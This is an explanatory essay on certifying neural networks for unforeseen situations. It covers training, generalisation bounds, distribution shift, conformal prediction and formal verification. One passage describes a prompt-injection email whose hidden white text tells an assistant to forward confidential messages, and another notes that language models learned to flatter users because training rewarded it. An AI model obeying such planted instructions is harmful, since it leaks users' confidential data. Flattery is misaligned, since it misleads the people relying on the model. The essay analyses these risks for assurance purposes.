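# Whether neural network behaviour can be certified for novel scenarios

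## What a certificate would have to promise about a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure sets using examples. Neural networks sort photographs and steer cars, and those called large language models write text and operate other software. A certificate is a statement by an accountable body that a named system meets a stated claim, under stated conditions, on stated evidence. Aircraft and lifts have certificates, but it is much less clear whether any body could responsibly issue one for a neural network, because a network in use encounters situations that nobody tested, and no engineer wrote the rules that determine its response.

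### How training sets the weights

Developers use neural networks for tasks whose rules nobody can write down. A hand-written program to spot cats in photographs would need code for whatever cats share across every pose, background and camera angle. Programmers never found that code, as Quanta Magazine explained in *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025). Computers now recognise cats because a training procedure adjusted networks on millions of examples.

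The introductory article *Opening the Black Box* (2025) describes a small network that assigns iris flowers to one of three subtypes using the length and width of their sepals and petals. Four input neurons, one for each measurement, connect to four neurons in a middle layer, and those connect to three output neurons, one for each subtype. Every connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the value passing along it. Each neuron after the inputs adds up the values it receives, plus a number of its own (its bias), and usually puts the total through a simple fixed function. The network has 4 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 28 weights and 7 biases, and engineers often call both weights or parameters. Large language models have the same ingredients, but with billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

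At the start the weights are random. The connection from the first measurement to the first middle neuron begins at −0.09, for no reason at all. The training program runs the network on 100 flowers of known subtype and boils its mistakes down to a single number, the error. Gradient descent then lowers that number step by step. For each weight w, the program calculates the slope of the error E, meaning how fast E would rise if w rose slightly, and moves w a little way in the opposite direction:

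new w = w − η × (slope of E with respect to w)

Here η is the step size, a small number the developers choose. Suppose a network has one weight, w, which multiplies its input, and an example has input 2 and right answer 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises w by 0.8 to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. Repeating the step brings w towards 3. When a network has many weights, the program updates them all at once, and nobody inspects the results one by one.

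After about five seconds of training, the iris network correctly classified 48 of 50 flowers that were not used in its training. A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text, and the procedure slightly adjusts its parameters after each of trillions of attempts. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, partly using human feedback.

### The argument that networks are "grown"

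In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei reports a remark by Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic and a pioneer in the study of networks' internal workings, that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but they do not design the mechanisms that form inside the network. Amodei contrasts this with a video game, where a character speaks a line because a person programmed it in. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it produces one word and not another.

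Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built by present methods would lead to human extinction. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the book's online companion, they distinguish the readable code that researchers write from the AI itself, which consists of the numbers that code adjusts. An expert can therefore know a great deal about the code and very little about the AI it produces. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they compare this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained the complete meaning of every number in the program and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. Soares and Yudkowsky put the present understanding of networks at less than a thousandth of that, though they admit they did not calculate the figure.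 In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they add that gradient descent amplifies whatever scores well, whether or not a developer wanted it. Language models, for example, learned to flatter users because training often rewarded it.

Critics accept most of this description but dispute what follows from it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly, whereas natural selection shapes a brain only through the genome. They therefore expect a close and predictable relationship between training data and behaviour: "You do get what you train for." They give the example of a person raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, who will very probably grow up to condemn it too. This is only partly reassuring for a certifier. Even if the upbringing works as described, the certifier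 would still want to know how many of those adults lend at interest when money is short, which cannot be worked out from the upbringing alone.

Trott makes a milder complaint in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, and one more useful here, that the metaphor doesn't specify what is unknown. Developers know the training objective, procedure, data, final weights and every arithmetic operation that turns an input into an output, but they do not know in advance which abilities will appear as by-products of the objective, or how particular weights produce particular behaviour. Some researchers think the weights are more readable than their colleagues believe. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

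Suppose, for example, that a firm wants an assistant that reads and answers email, and requires that it never forward a message marked confidential to an outside address. In a conventional program, a reviewer can find the line that blocks such forwarding. The line exists because of the requirement. By reading it, the reviewer can check that it covers messages nobody has sent yet, and can predict what deleting it would do. Aviation authorities require flight software to have this kind of trace between requirements and code. *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026) describes built technology in general as something in which every part has a reason that its engineer could explain.

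A language model that does the same job has billions of weights, one of which might have a value of 0.0317. No requirement refers to that weight. It contributes a little to replies about both confidential contracts and lunch, and its value is what training arrived at while lowering the error. Anyone with access can read all the weights, but somebody has to run the model to find out how it responds to new prompts because, as Quanta Magazine warns, the weights are of little use for predicting this.

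### The parts of a certificate

A certificate for the email assistant would need five entries.

| Part | What the certifier has to settle | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exactly which product the certificate covers | One version of the weights, with its instructions, its filters and the mail software it can operate |
| Claim | What the system must or must not do | It does not forward messages marked confidential to outside addresses |
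| Conditions | Where, and against whom, the claim holds | English-language office mail at one firm; strangers can write to the assistant but cannot change its instructions |
| Evidence | What the developers and testers did and found | Proofs, test results, operating records |
| Confidence | How strongly the evidence supports the claim | A proof, a failure rate with a margin for bad luck, or a judgement with reasons |

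The system entry causes more trouble for a trained network than for most products, because further training can change every weight at once. The old test results then describe a different system. An engineer who edits one line of ordinary code can often show that the rest of the program is unchanged. The claim needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "Gives helpful replies" is too vague, but the rule about confidential messages qualifies because an auditor can search the log of sent mail for violations.

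Support for a claim comes in three strengths. The strongest is a proof, which covers every input in a stated set. If the set is all messages of up to 10,000 characters, the claim holds for even the strangest of them, but only as the specification defines it. A statistical bound is weaker. A tester who samples the firm's mail at random might conclude, with 95% confidence, that the assistant breaks the rule on at most one message in 10,000. The one in 10,000 allows for failures, the 95% allows for an unlucky sample, and both figures apply only to mail from the same source. A sample therefore cannot show that the assistant never breaks the rule. The weakest support is an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a given use. It can cover matters that proof and sampling cannot, such as whether the firm's staff will notice a bad reply,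 but its steps may be wrong by an amount that no calculation measures.

### Four kinds of novel scenario

Nearly every message the assistant receives is new, in that nobody has written it before, so novelty alone cannot rule out a certificate. Whether a certificate is possible depends on how the message is new.

Novel inputs usually differ only slightly from the training and test data. For example, a colleague might ask to move Thursday's meeting in words that appear in no training or test message, although thousands of those messages contain similar requests. The 48 correctly classified irises are evidence about this kind of novelty, because the test flowers came at random from the same collection as the training flowers.

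Then the firm buys a competitor, and contract disputes rise from one message in 500 to one in five. Each message may be ordinary, but the mix has changed, so an average failure rate measured on the old mix no longer applies. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a difference between the mix of cases a model was trained or tested on and the mix it receives in use. *Opening the Black Box* gives the example of a network trained only on flowers with very small petals and sepals, which would probably do badly on ordinary flowers.

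A message may also fall outside the operational design domain, the declared range of conditions in which a certifier has approved the system. For example, the assistant might be approved for English office mail but receive a message in Portuguese with a scanned hospital form attached. The certifier made no promise about such a case, which protects the certifier but does little for the user, because the assistant will probably answer anyway. Unless somebody checks incoming mail against the declared conditions, nobody will notice that the approval doesn't cover the message.

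Finally, a stranger may write a message designed to make the assistant fail. It might look like a query about an invoice but contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten confidential messages to an outside address. Adversarial inputs can look like ordinary messages, so screening for unusual inputs will not reliably catch them.

### Why security is a different promise from safety

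Engineers usually use "safety" when harm is accidental and "security" when someone intends it, and the two require different mathematical claims. Let F be the set of messages on which the assistant breaks its rule. A safety claim can be that a randomly drawn everyday message has at most some small probability ε of being in F. An attacker chooses messages deliberately, so the security claim is that F contains no message the attacker can find and send.

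If ε is one in a million and the firm receives 2,000 messages a day, accidental failures happen about once every 500 days, which many firms would accept. But an attacker who knows one failing message can send it immediately, both to this firm and to every other firm that uses the same weights. An attacker who doesn't know one can guess at random. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, a million attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts should need fewer. Amodei points out that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into doing what its developers tried to prevent, and that people discover them only by trial. A tester who finds none cannot tell whether F is empty or the search was too short.

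Strictly, a certificate does not require F to be empty. Every password-protected account has a string of characters that opens it, and the account is protected because that string takes so long to find. A certificate that relies on this kind of difficulty needs a threat model, which states who might attack and with what access, skill and number of attempts, and a reason to think such an attacker will fail. For a long random password, the reason comes from calculating how many guesses the attacker would need. Nobody has a comparable calculation for how hard it is to find a message that misleads a language model.

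Barnett and colleagues give little weight to strange behaviour under jailbreaks as a guide to future superintelligent systems, because they see no reason to expect that such systems will face adversarially chosen inputs. Even if they are right, the email assistant can still receive such inputs, because anyone can write to its address.

### Drugs, pilots and large programs

Other fields have never made full understanding a condition of approval. Regulators license drugs whose mechanism pharmacologists cannot fully explain, examiners license pilots without inspecting their brains, and large conventional programs contain more code than any one person has read. Commenters on the forum post *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* raise similar objections. One groups trained networks with plant cultivars and most pharmaceutical drugs, as artefacts whose behaviour has no straightforward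 explanation. Another adds the weather, rocket exhaust and other people's brains, and is still comfortable flying. That commenter also argues that developers can exert control earlier, by altering the training, just as engineers can alter a rocket even though nobody can steer its exhaust after ignition. Barnett and colleagues observe that cars and planes became safer through successive versions, tests and repairs, and that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way.

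The objection shows that opacity alone does not rule out certification. But certifiers in these other fields can rely on more than understanding. A drug does not endanger people who do not take it, as a reply in the forum thread notes, and the patients in a trial have much the same biology as later patients. An examiner who watches a pilot for a few hours draws on a century of experience with how people who can land in one crosswind cope with another. Pilots also differ from one another, so a second pilot catches many of the first one's mistakes, whereas copies of a network share every flaw. Nobody may understand the whole of a large program, but somebody can look up the reason for most of its parts, and an engineer who finds a fault can usually trace it to particular lines and change them with predictable effect.

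Neural networks lack most of this. Nobody can yet set firm limits on their behaviour, and Amodei says this is why firms keep them out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses. People have only short experience with them, and each retraining makes part of that experience out of date. Fixing faults over successive versions is a good reason to expect the next version to be better, but a certificate has to cover the current one.

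The firm could put a few lines of conventional code between the network and the outgoing mail server to block confidential messages to outside addresses, whatever the network produces. For that one claim, the certificate would rest on code that a reviewer can read. It would not cover the work the firm bought the assistant to do, which is to choose which messages to answer and write the replies.

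## What training data alone can guarantee

Nobody can tell from the weights which messages the email assistant will handle badly, but its developers have a record of how it performed on its training examples. They can use learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to turn this record into a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on a model's error on new cases drawn from the same source as its training data.

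### The simplest bound

Suppose somebody fixes a model before looking at any data. Its true error is the share of all cases from the source that it gets wrong. Its observed error is the share it gets wrong among n cases drawn independently from that source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how often luck makes the observed error too low by more than a margin ε:

probability that (true error > observed error + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

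Training breaks the assumption that the model was chosen before the examples were seen. It selects a model for doing well on those examples, and some models do well by luck. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, even though none of them can predict coin tosses.

The remedy is a margin wide enough for every model that training could have produced. Let H be the set of those models and |H| their number. The chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, |H| × e^(−2nε²). Set this sum equal to δ, the risk of an unlucky sample that the certifier will accept, and solve for ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

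true error ≤ observed error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because the inequality covers all of H at once, it holds however the developers trained the model.

If a model can be described in 100,000 bits, there are at most 2^100,000 such models, so ln|H| is at most 100,000 × 0.693, or about 69,315. A δ of 5% adds about 3. With a million independent training cases, the margin is √(69,318 / 2,000,000), or about 0.19. If the model got 2% of those cases wrong, the certifier can be 95% confident that it will get at most 21% of new ones wrong. The margin is wide because the same cases were used to train the model and to estimate its error rate. If the developers had kept the million cases out of training and tested only the finished model on them, |H| would be 1 and the margin about 0.001.

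For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the description takes 16 billion bits and the margin is about 74. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is true but useless, which researchers call "vacuous". Bringing the margin back to 0.19 would take 160 billion independent cases.

### Shorter descriptions, tighter bounds

The naive count treats every setting of the weights as equally plausible. An analyst can instead divide a total probability of 1 among the possible models before looking at the data. If model h receives the share P(h), then ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in the formula. Analysts usually give larger shares to models with short descriptions, so for a network that compresses to C bits, this term is roughly C × 0.693, regardless of how many weights the network has. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this approach to random mixtures of models.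 The corresponding term in these bounds measures how far the mixture has moved from the initial shares, and for a single model it is again ln(1/P(h)).

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to obtain a non-vacuous bound for a neural network, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025). By 2022, a compression method had produced a bound of 40.9% on the error of MobileViT, an image classifier.

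Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues later obtained the first such bounds for large language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). Words in a document depend on one another, so they counted each document as one independent case, which left them with few cases per weight. They therefore trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, in a form that compresses extremely well. They could then guarantee that it predicts the wrong next token (a word or part of a word) at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. For GPT-2 trained normally, the bound was 100%. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, so the guarantee applied to a model with little practical use.

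A year later, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted tokens instead of documents, using a theorem about sequences that does not require independence. Its bounds covered LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-weight model that writes good text, after each weight was rounded to two bits. With 140 billion bits and 1.2 trillion tokens, even the simple formula gives a margin of about 0.20. The paper's bound on next-token error was 58.26% for this model and 47.50% for the 7-billion-weight version. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the bounds by accounting for how much a model's loss varies between tokens. These newer bounds improve as models grow, when developers increase data and weights together.

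These results help to explain why language models do more than memorise, but they limit a quantity that few certifiers would ask about. The token-level bounds concern how well a model would predict the next token if it were drawn afresh after each passage in the training text. They do not cover other passages. In defence of the measure, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues estimated it for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That makes it a good indicator, but a correlation across a few models guarantees nothing about another model. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that the quality of what a model writes may matter more than its next-token loss. No known method turns a limit on next-token errors into a limit on how often the email assistant forwards confidential mail.

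Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound something closer to a certifier's concerns. They study judges, language models that label another model's replies as safe or unsafe, and train only a tiny adjustment to an existing judge. The judge's billions of weights were fixed before the certification data came in, so only the bits needed to describe the adjustment count towards the bound. For one judge with 8 billion weights, that can be as few as 80 bits, and the simple formula then gives a margin of about 0.2 with 792 labelled cases.

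With the compact adjustment, the bounds on the judges' error ranged from 0.169 to 0.226 on BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled prompts and replies. A standard adjustment of the same judges needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits and gave a vacuous bound of 1.000. The compact adjustment made the judges easier to certify but raised their test error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

Even by the best of these figures, the judge could mislabel one reply in six, with false alarms and missed dangers counted equally. The guarantee also lapses if anyone changes the monitored model, its standing instructions, its text-generation settings or the mix of prompts. Much smaller error rates are hard to guarantee this way because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n. For the 100,000-bit model, a margin of one in 10,000 would take about 3.5 trillion cases, although a tighter margin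 can be calculated if there are no failures.

### Why data need an assumption

All of these bounds assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a better training procedure cannot remove the need for some such assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a version of the theorem in which a problem is any assignment of labels to a finite set of inputs. Averaged over all possible assignments with equal weight, every learning algorithm has an error rate of (k − 1)/k on inputs outside its training data, where k is the number of labels. With two labels, that is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. This is because, for any unseen input, each label appears in equally many of the assignments that match the training data, so the training data leave every label equally likely.

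This is compatible with the generalisation bound, because under most of those assignments the labels are noise, so no short model fits the training data and the observed error stays high.

The usual objection is that the real world is not a random assignment. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if all assignments had equal weight, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after 1,000 years of blue skies. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are biased towards the same structure. The success of networks on so many tasks makes this plausible, but it is still a claim about the world, and a certifier who relies on it should state it as an assumption.

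A preference for simple rules does not remove the problem either. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first digit. An algorithm that trains on the first eight strings receives only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses decide which strings it trains on, the algorithm will very probably find the right rule. The results differ because of the sampling, as the true rule and the preference for simplicity are the same in both cases.

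### When the source changes

After the firm buys its competitor, the assistant has a source domain, the old mail, and a target domain, the new mail. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, relate the errors on the two. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound for any model h in H is

target error ≤ source error + D + λ

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single model in H can achieve, and h* is the model that achieves it.

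The proof has three steps. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. The rate at which h and h* disagree differs by at most D between target and source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus D, plus the errors of h* on source and target, which sum to λ.

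Anyone with enough unlabelled mail from both firms can estimate D, because checking whether two models disagree does not require the right answer. A very large class of models, though, may require more mail than anyone has. Measuring λ requires correct labels for the target. Suppose both firms stamp some messages "private", but the buyer uses the stamp for trade secrets and the competitor uses it for lunch invitations. The messages may look alike, so D is close to zero, but a rule that works at one firm fails at the other. In the extreme case where every label is reversed, any model that is right on one domain is wrong on the other, so λ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in most practical cases, but unlabelled target data cannot confirm this.

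*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid λ, but its bound does not follow from its assumptions. The paper assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same and that only the mix of inputs changes, by at most a known distance ρ. It concludes that the target error is at most the source error plus ρ × L, where L limits how fast the model's loss can change as its input changes. The proof treats neighbouring inputs as if they had the same right answers. A model that calls every message "not confidential" has L = 0, so the bound implies that its error can never rise, but its error does rise when a larger share of the mail is confidential. Repairing the proof would require a limit on how quickly right answers change from one input to the next, and checking that limit requires labels again.

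### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible labels instead of limiting the model's error. The set contains the correct label with a chosen probability. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. Suppose the firm's classifier gives each message a probability of being routine, confidential or legal, and the firm will accept a miss rate α of 10%.

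1. Collect n = 99 labelled messages that the developers did not use in training.
2. Score each message as one minus the probability the classifier gave to its correct label. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up if necessary. Here that is the 90th smallest; suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new message, list every label whose score would be at most 0.7, meaning every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

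If the classifier gives a new message 0.55 for routine, 0.35 for confidential and 0.10 for legal, the list contains "routine" and "confidential", and the firm can send the message to a person. The list has at least a 90% chance of including the correct label, even if the classifier is poor, because a poor classifier produces longer lists.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old messages and the new one is equally likely. The new message's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of falling among the lowest 90. Exchangeability holds for independent draws from one source, but it generally fails when the old messages were sent before the merger and the new one after it.

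The 90% coverage is also an average. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing about the rest. It can reach 90% coverage while being wrong on every case it did not memorise. Finite data generally cannot guarantee coverage for each individual input unless the lists become uselessly long or the analyst makes strong assumptions. Zhou and colleagues' method trains a second model to predict where the first will fail. It makes no assumption about the type of shift, but it needs a small labelled sample from the new population.

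Certifying each group of cases separately is a compromise, and *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many test cases it requires. The paper studies gates, which let a model act when it appears reliable and otherwise pass the case on, for example to a person. Suppose a certifier requires the model to be right on 90% of accepted cases, and its true accuracy on them is 95%. An 80% chance of obtaining the certificate then requires 179 accepted test cases for one group, or 450 per group for fifty groups at once. If the true accuracy is only 91%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

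### What a shift did to a certified gate

Priye and colleagues also changed conditions after certification. They used CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, including some it cannot handle. When these out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the gate's precision (the share of accepted cases that were right) fell to 0.753, below the target of 0.90.

Reweighting can correct for a change in the mix of requests. If a type of request has become three times as common, each old example of it counts three times as much when the gate is recalibrated. With the exact proportions, reweighting restored precision to 0.935, but the gate accepted only 45.5% of requests. An operator would usually have to estimate the proportions, and with estimates the gate accepted 68.7% of requests at a precision of 0.867, below the target.

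They then kept the requests the same but made some of the model's confident right answers wrong, as would happen if a firm changed its policy. This is the situation λ describes, and reweighting cannot help because the inputs look the same. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating on newly labelled cases brought precision back to 0.913, with 51.7% of requests accepted. At 10%, they could not certify any gate.

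Monitoring would have been too slow to stop the gate from accepting cases after a shift had invalidated its certificate. The monitor obtained correct labels for 5% of traffic and checked for shifts at 40 checkpoints. Within 2,000 probes, it detected only 11.3% of shifts with a severity of 2.5%.

### Reach across the four kinds of novelty

| Result | Fresh case of a familiar sort | Shifted conditions | Outside the declared domain | Chosen by an adversary |
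|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation and PAC-Bayes bounds | Yes, on average | No | No | No |
| Token-level bounds for language models | Only the next token after passages from the training text | No | No | No |
| Ben-David and colleagues' bound | Yes, on average | Only if λ is known to be small | Only if λ is known to be small, and D is likely to be large | No |
| Conformal prediction | Yes, on average | After recalibration on labelled cases from the new conditions | No | No |
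| Reweighting | Not needed | If only the mix changes, in known proportions | Only for types already in the old data | No |

Reweighting could handle the out-of-scope requests in CLINC, which lie outside the assistant's domain, only because the calibration data already contained some. The firm's old mail contains nothing like a Portuguese message with a scanned hospital form, so there are no examples to weight more heavily.

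Lamb and colleagues note that their certification sample may include adversarial prompts, as one of their four test sets does. The bound then covers the average error on new attacks from the same source, but not an attacker who searches for cases that this particular judge gets wrong. A certified error of 0.169 means there could still be many such cases.

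## Proving properties of a finished network

Guarantees that come from data are averages, so an attacker may still find an input that makes the network fail. Formal verification can rule out such failures within a stated set of inputs. An engineer treats the finished network as a mathematical function with fixed weights and proves that it meets a specification for every input in the set.

### A proof by hand

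Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between 0 and 1. Its two middle neurons use ReLU, a function that returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

The specification is that the output y never falls below 0. A tester could try a million inputs without finding a violation, and infinitely many would remain untested.

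The simplest method of proof is interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of each quantity. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and so does h1. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. The lowest value of y that these ranges allow is 0 − 1 = −1, and the highest is 2 − 0 = 2. This proves that y stays within [−1, 2], but not that y ≥ 0. For y to reach −1, h1 would have to be 0 while h2 was 1, which is impossible because h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h2 is 1 only when x1 is 1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the ranges of h1 and h2 separately, even though both neurons depend on the same inputs.

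Straight-line limits preserve some of that connection. Write z for x1 − x2. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line that joins its two end points, so h2 ≤ (z + 1)/2. Since x1 + x2 is never negative, h1 is exactly x1 + x2. Therefore

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = x1/2 + 3x2/2 − 1/2

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −1/2. This is better than −1 but still not a proof.

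Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 is exactly x1 − x2, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2, which is never negative. If x1 < x2, then h2 is 0, so y = x1 + x2, which is also never negative. These cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

### How tools automate the proof

Verification tools apply the same steps to networks with thousands or millions of weights. In bound propagation, a tool computes ranges or straight-line limits for the first layer, uses them to compute limits for the second, and continues to the output. If a neuron's input z can lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be chosen in different ways, and the best tools adjust it by gradient methods to make the final limit as tight as they can.

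When the limits are too loose, the tool uses branch and bound. It picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes new limits for each. It discards a case once the limits prove the specification there, and splits the remaining cases further. Most tools also search for a counterexample, an input in the set that breaks the specification. A run therefore ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

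For networks with few inputs, a tool can split the input ranges instead of the neurons, but this does not always work. In the example above, y is exactly 0 along the edge where x2 = 0. However finely the tool splits the square of inputs, interval arithmetic gives a lower limit slightly below 0 for some of the pieces on that edge, so the tool can never finish the proof. Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 works because it makes the ReLU exactly linear in each case.

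Each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons can produce more than 10^15 cases, so tools depend on bounds tight enough to rule out most of them without checking each one.

### Why the worst case is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in the worst case, and such a method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

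The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. This clause fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, so the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Adding up one such neuron per clause gives 0 exactly when every clause holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't stand for true or false, so to rule them out the network also adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over every variable x. This expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals 0, so a tool that could quickly verify any network could also quickly solve any such puzzle.

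This result concerns the hardest networks, and ordinary ones may be much easier to verify. Even networks that encode puzzles are not always hard. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built 100 of these to test verification tools, using puzzles with up to 100 variables each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved all 100.

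### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for possible turn advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

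Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools each settled all 186 within 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 checks and found a counterexample in the other 47, which is a specific encounter in which the network violates the property.

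A proved property holds for every encounter whose five inputs stay within the stated ranges, whether or not the encounter resembles the training data. It still holds if the mix of encounters changes or a hostile pilot chooses the approach. None of the bounds from learning theory offers this guarantee. But the networks have only about 13,000 weights each, and their inputs are physical quantities for which an engineer can specify meaningful ranges.

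### What the competitions measured

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which research teams run their tools on the same networks and specifications. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois, won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it settled 2,575 checks on the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks on the 2026 main track, or 94%. On one pair of image classifiers that appeared in both years, the share it settled rose from 64.5% to 80%.

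The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 checks, and the organisers recorded no wrong results for it. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Writing a good verification tool evidently takes less work than it used to, which should help certifiers who want a second tool to check the first.

The 94% is a poor guide to how many networks in use could be verified, because researchers choose benchmarks that the tools can handle. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, settled 1,551 of the checks in 2026, or 46%. On one benchmark designed to include harder cases, the winner settled only 38 of 60.

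Size is the other restriction. The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and a language model with 70 billion is about 500 times larger. Language models are also harder to verify because they use a more complicated architecture, the transformer. The competition's transformer benchmark contains image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. Its designers made them shallow and narrow so that the tools could handle them.

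Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness. The tool tries to prove that no small change to the pixels of a correctly classified photograph alters the network's answer. One classifier in the 2026 competition sorts small photographs into ten classes. Its developer used a training method designed to make such proofs easier, and it classified 83.5% of test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the test photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 levels out of 255, a change few people would notice. Stronger guarantees currently come with a large loss of ordinary accuracy. A similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels classified 57.2% of photographs correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 35.5%.

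### Mistakes in the verification tools

A verification tool is sound if it never approves a network that violates the specification. Most of these tools use sound mathematics, but their code can have bugs. In 2025, under the organisers' stricter rule for accepting counterexamples, SobolBox gave 55 wrong results, NeuralSAT 5 and CORA 2. Under a rule that allowed a rounding error of one in a million, the counts rose to 437, 17 and 20, and two more tools had errors. Most of the wrong results came from SobolBox, whose developer says its proofs are only "high-confidence".

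On one benchmark of 200 checks, the verification tool NNV reported 190 proofs and another tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 29 counterexamples, so the two must have contradicted each other on at least 19 checks. NNV includes a method for larger networks that uses conformal prediction and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which may explain the contradictions. A certifier told only that a property was "verified" would not know whether it had been proved or given a probabilistic guarantee.

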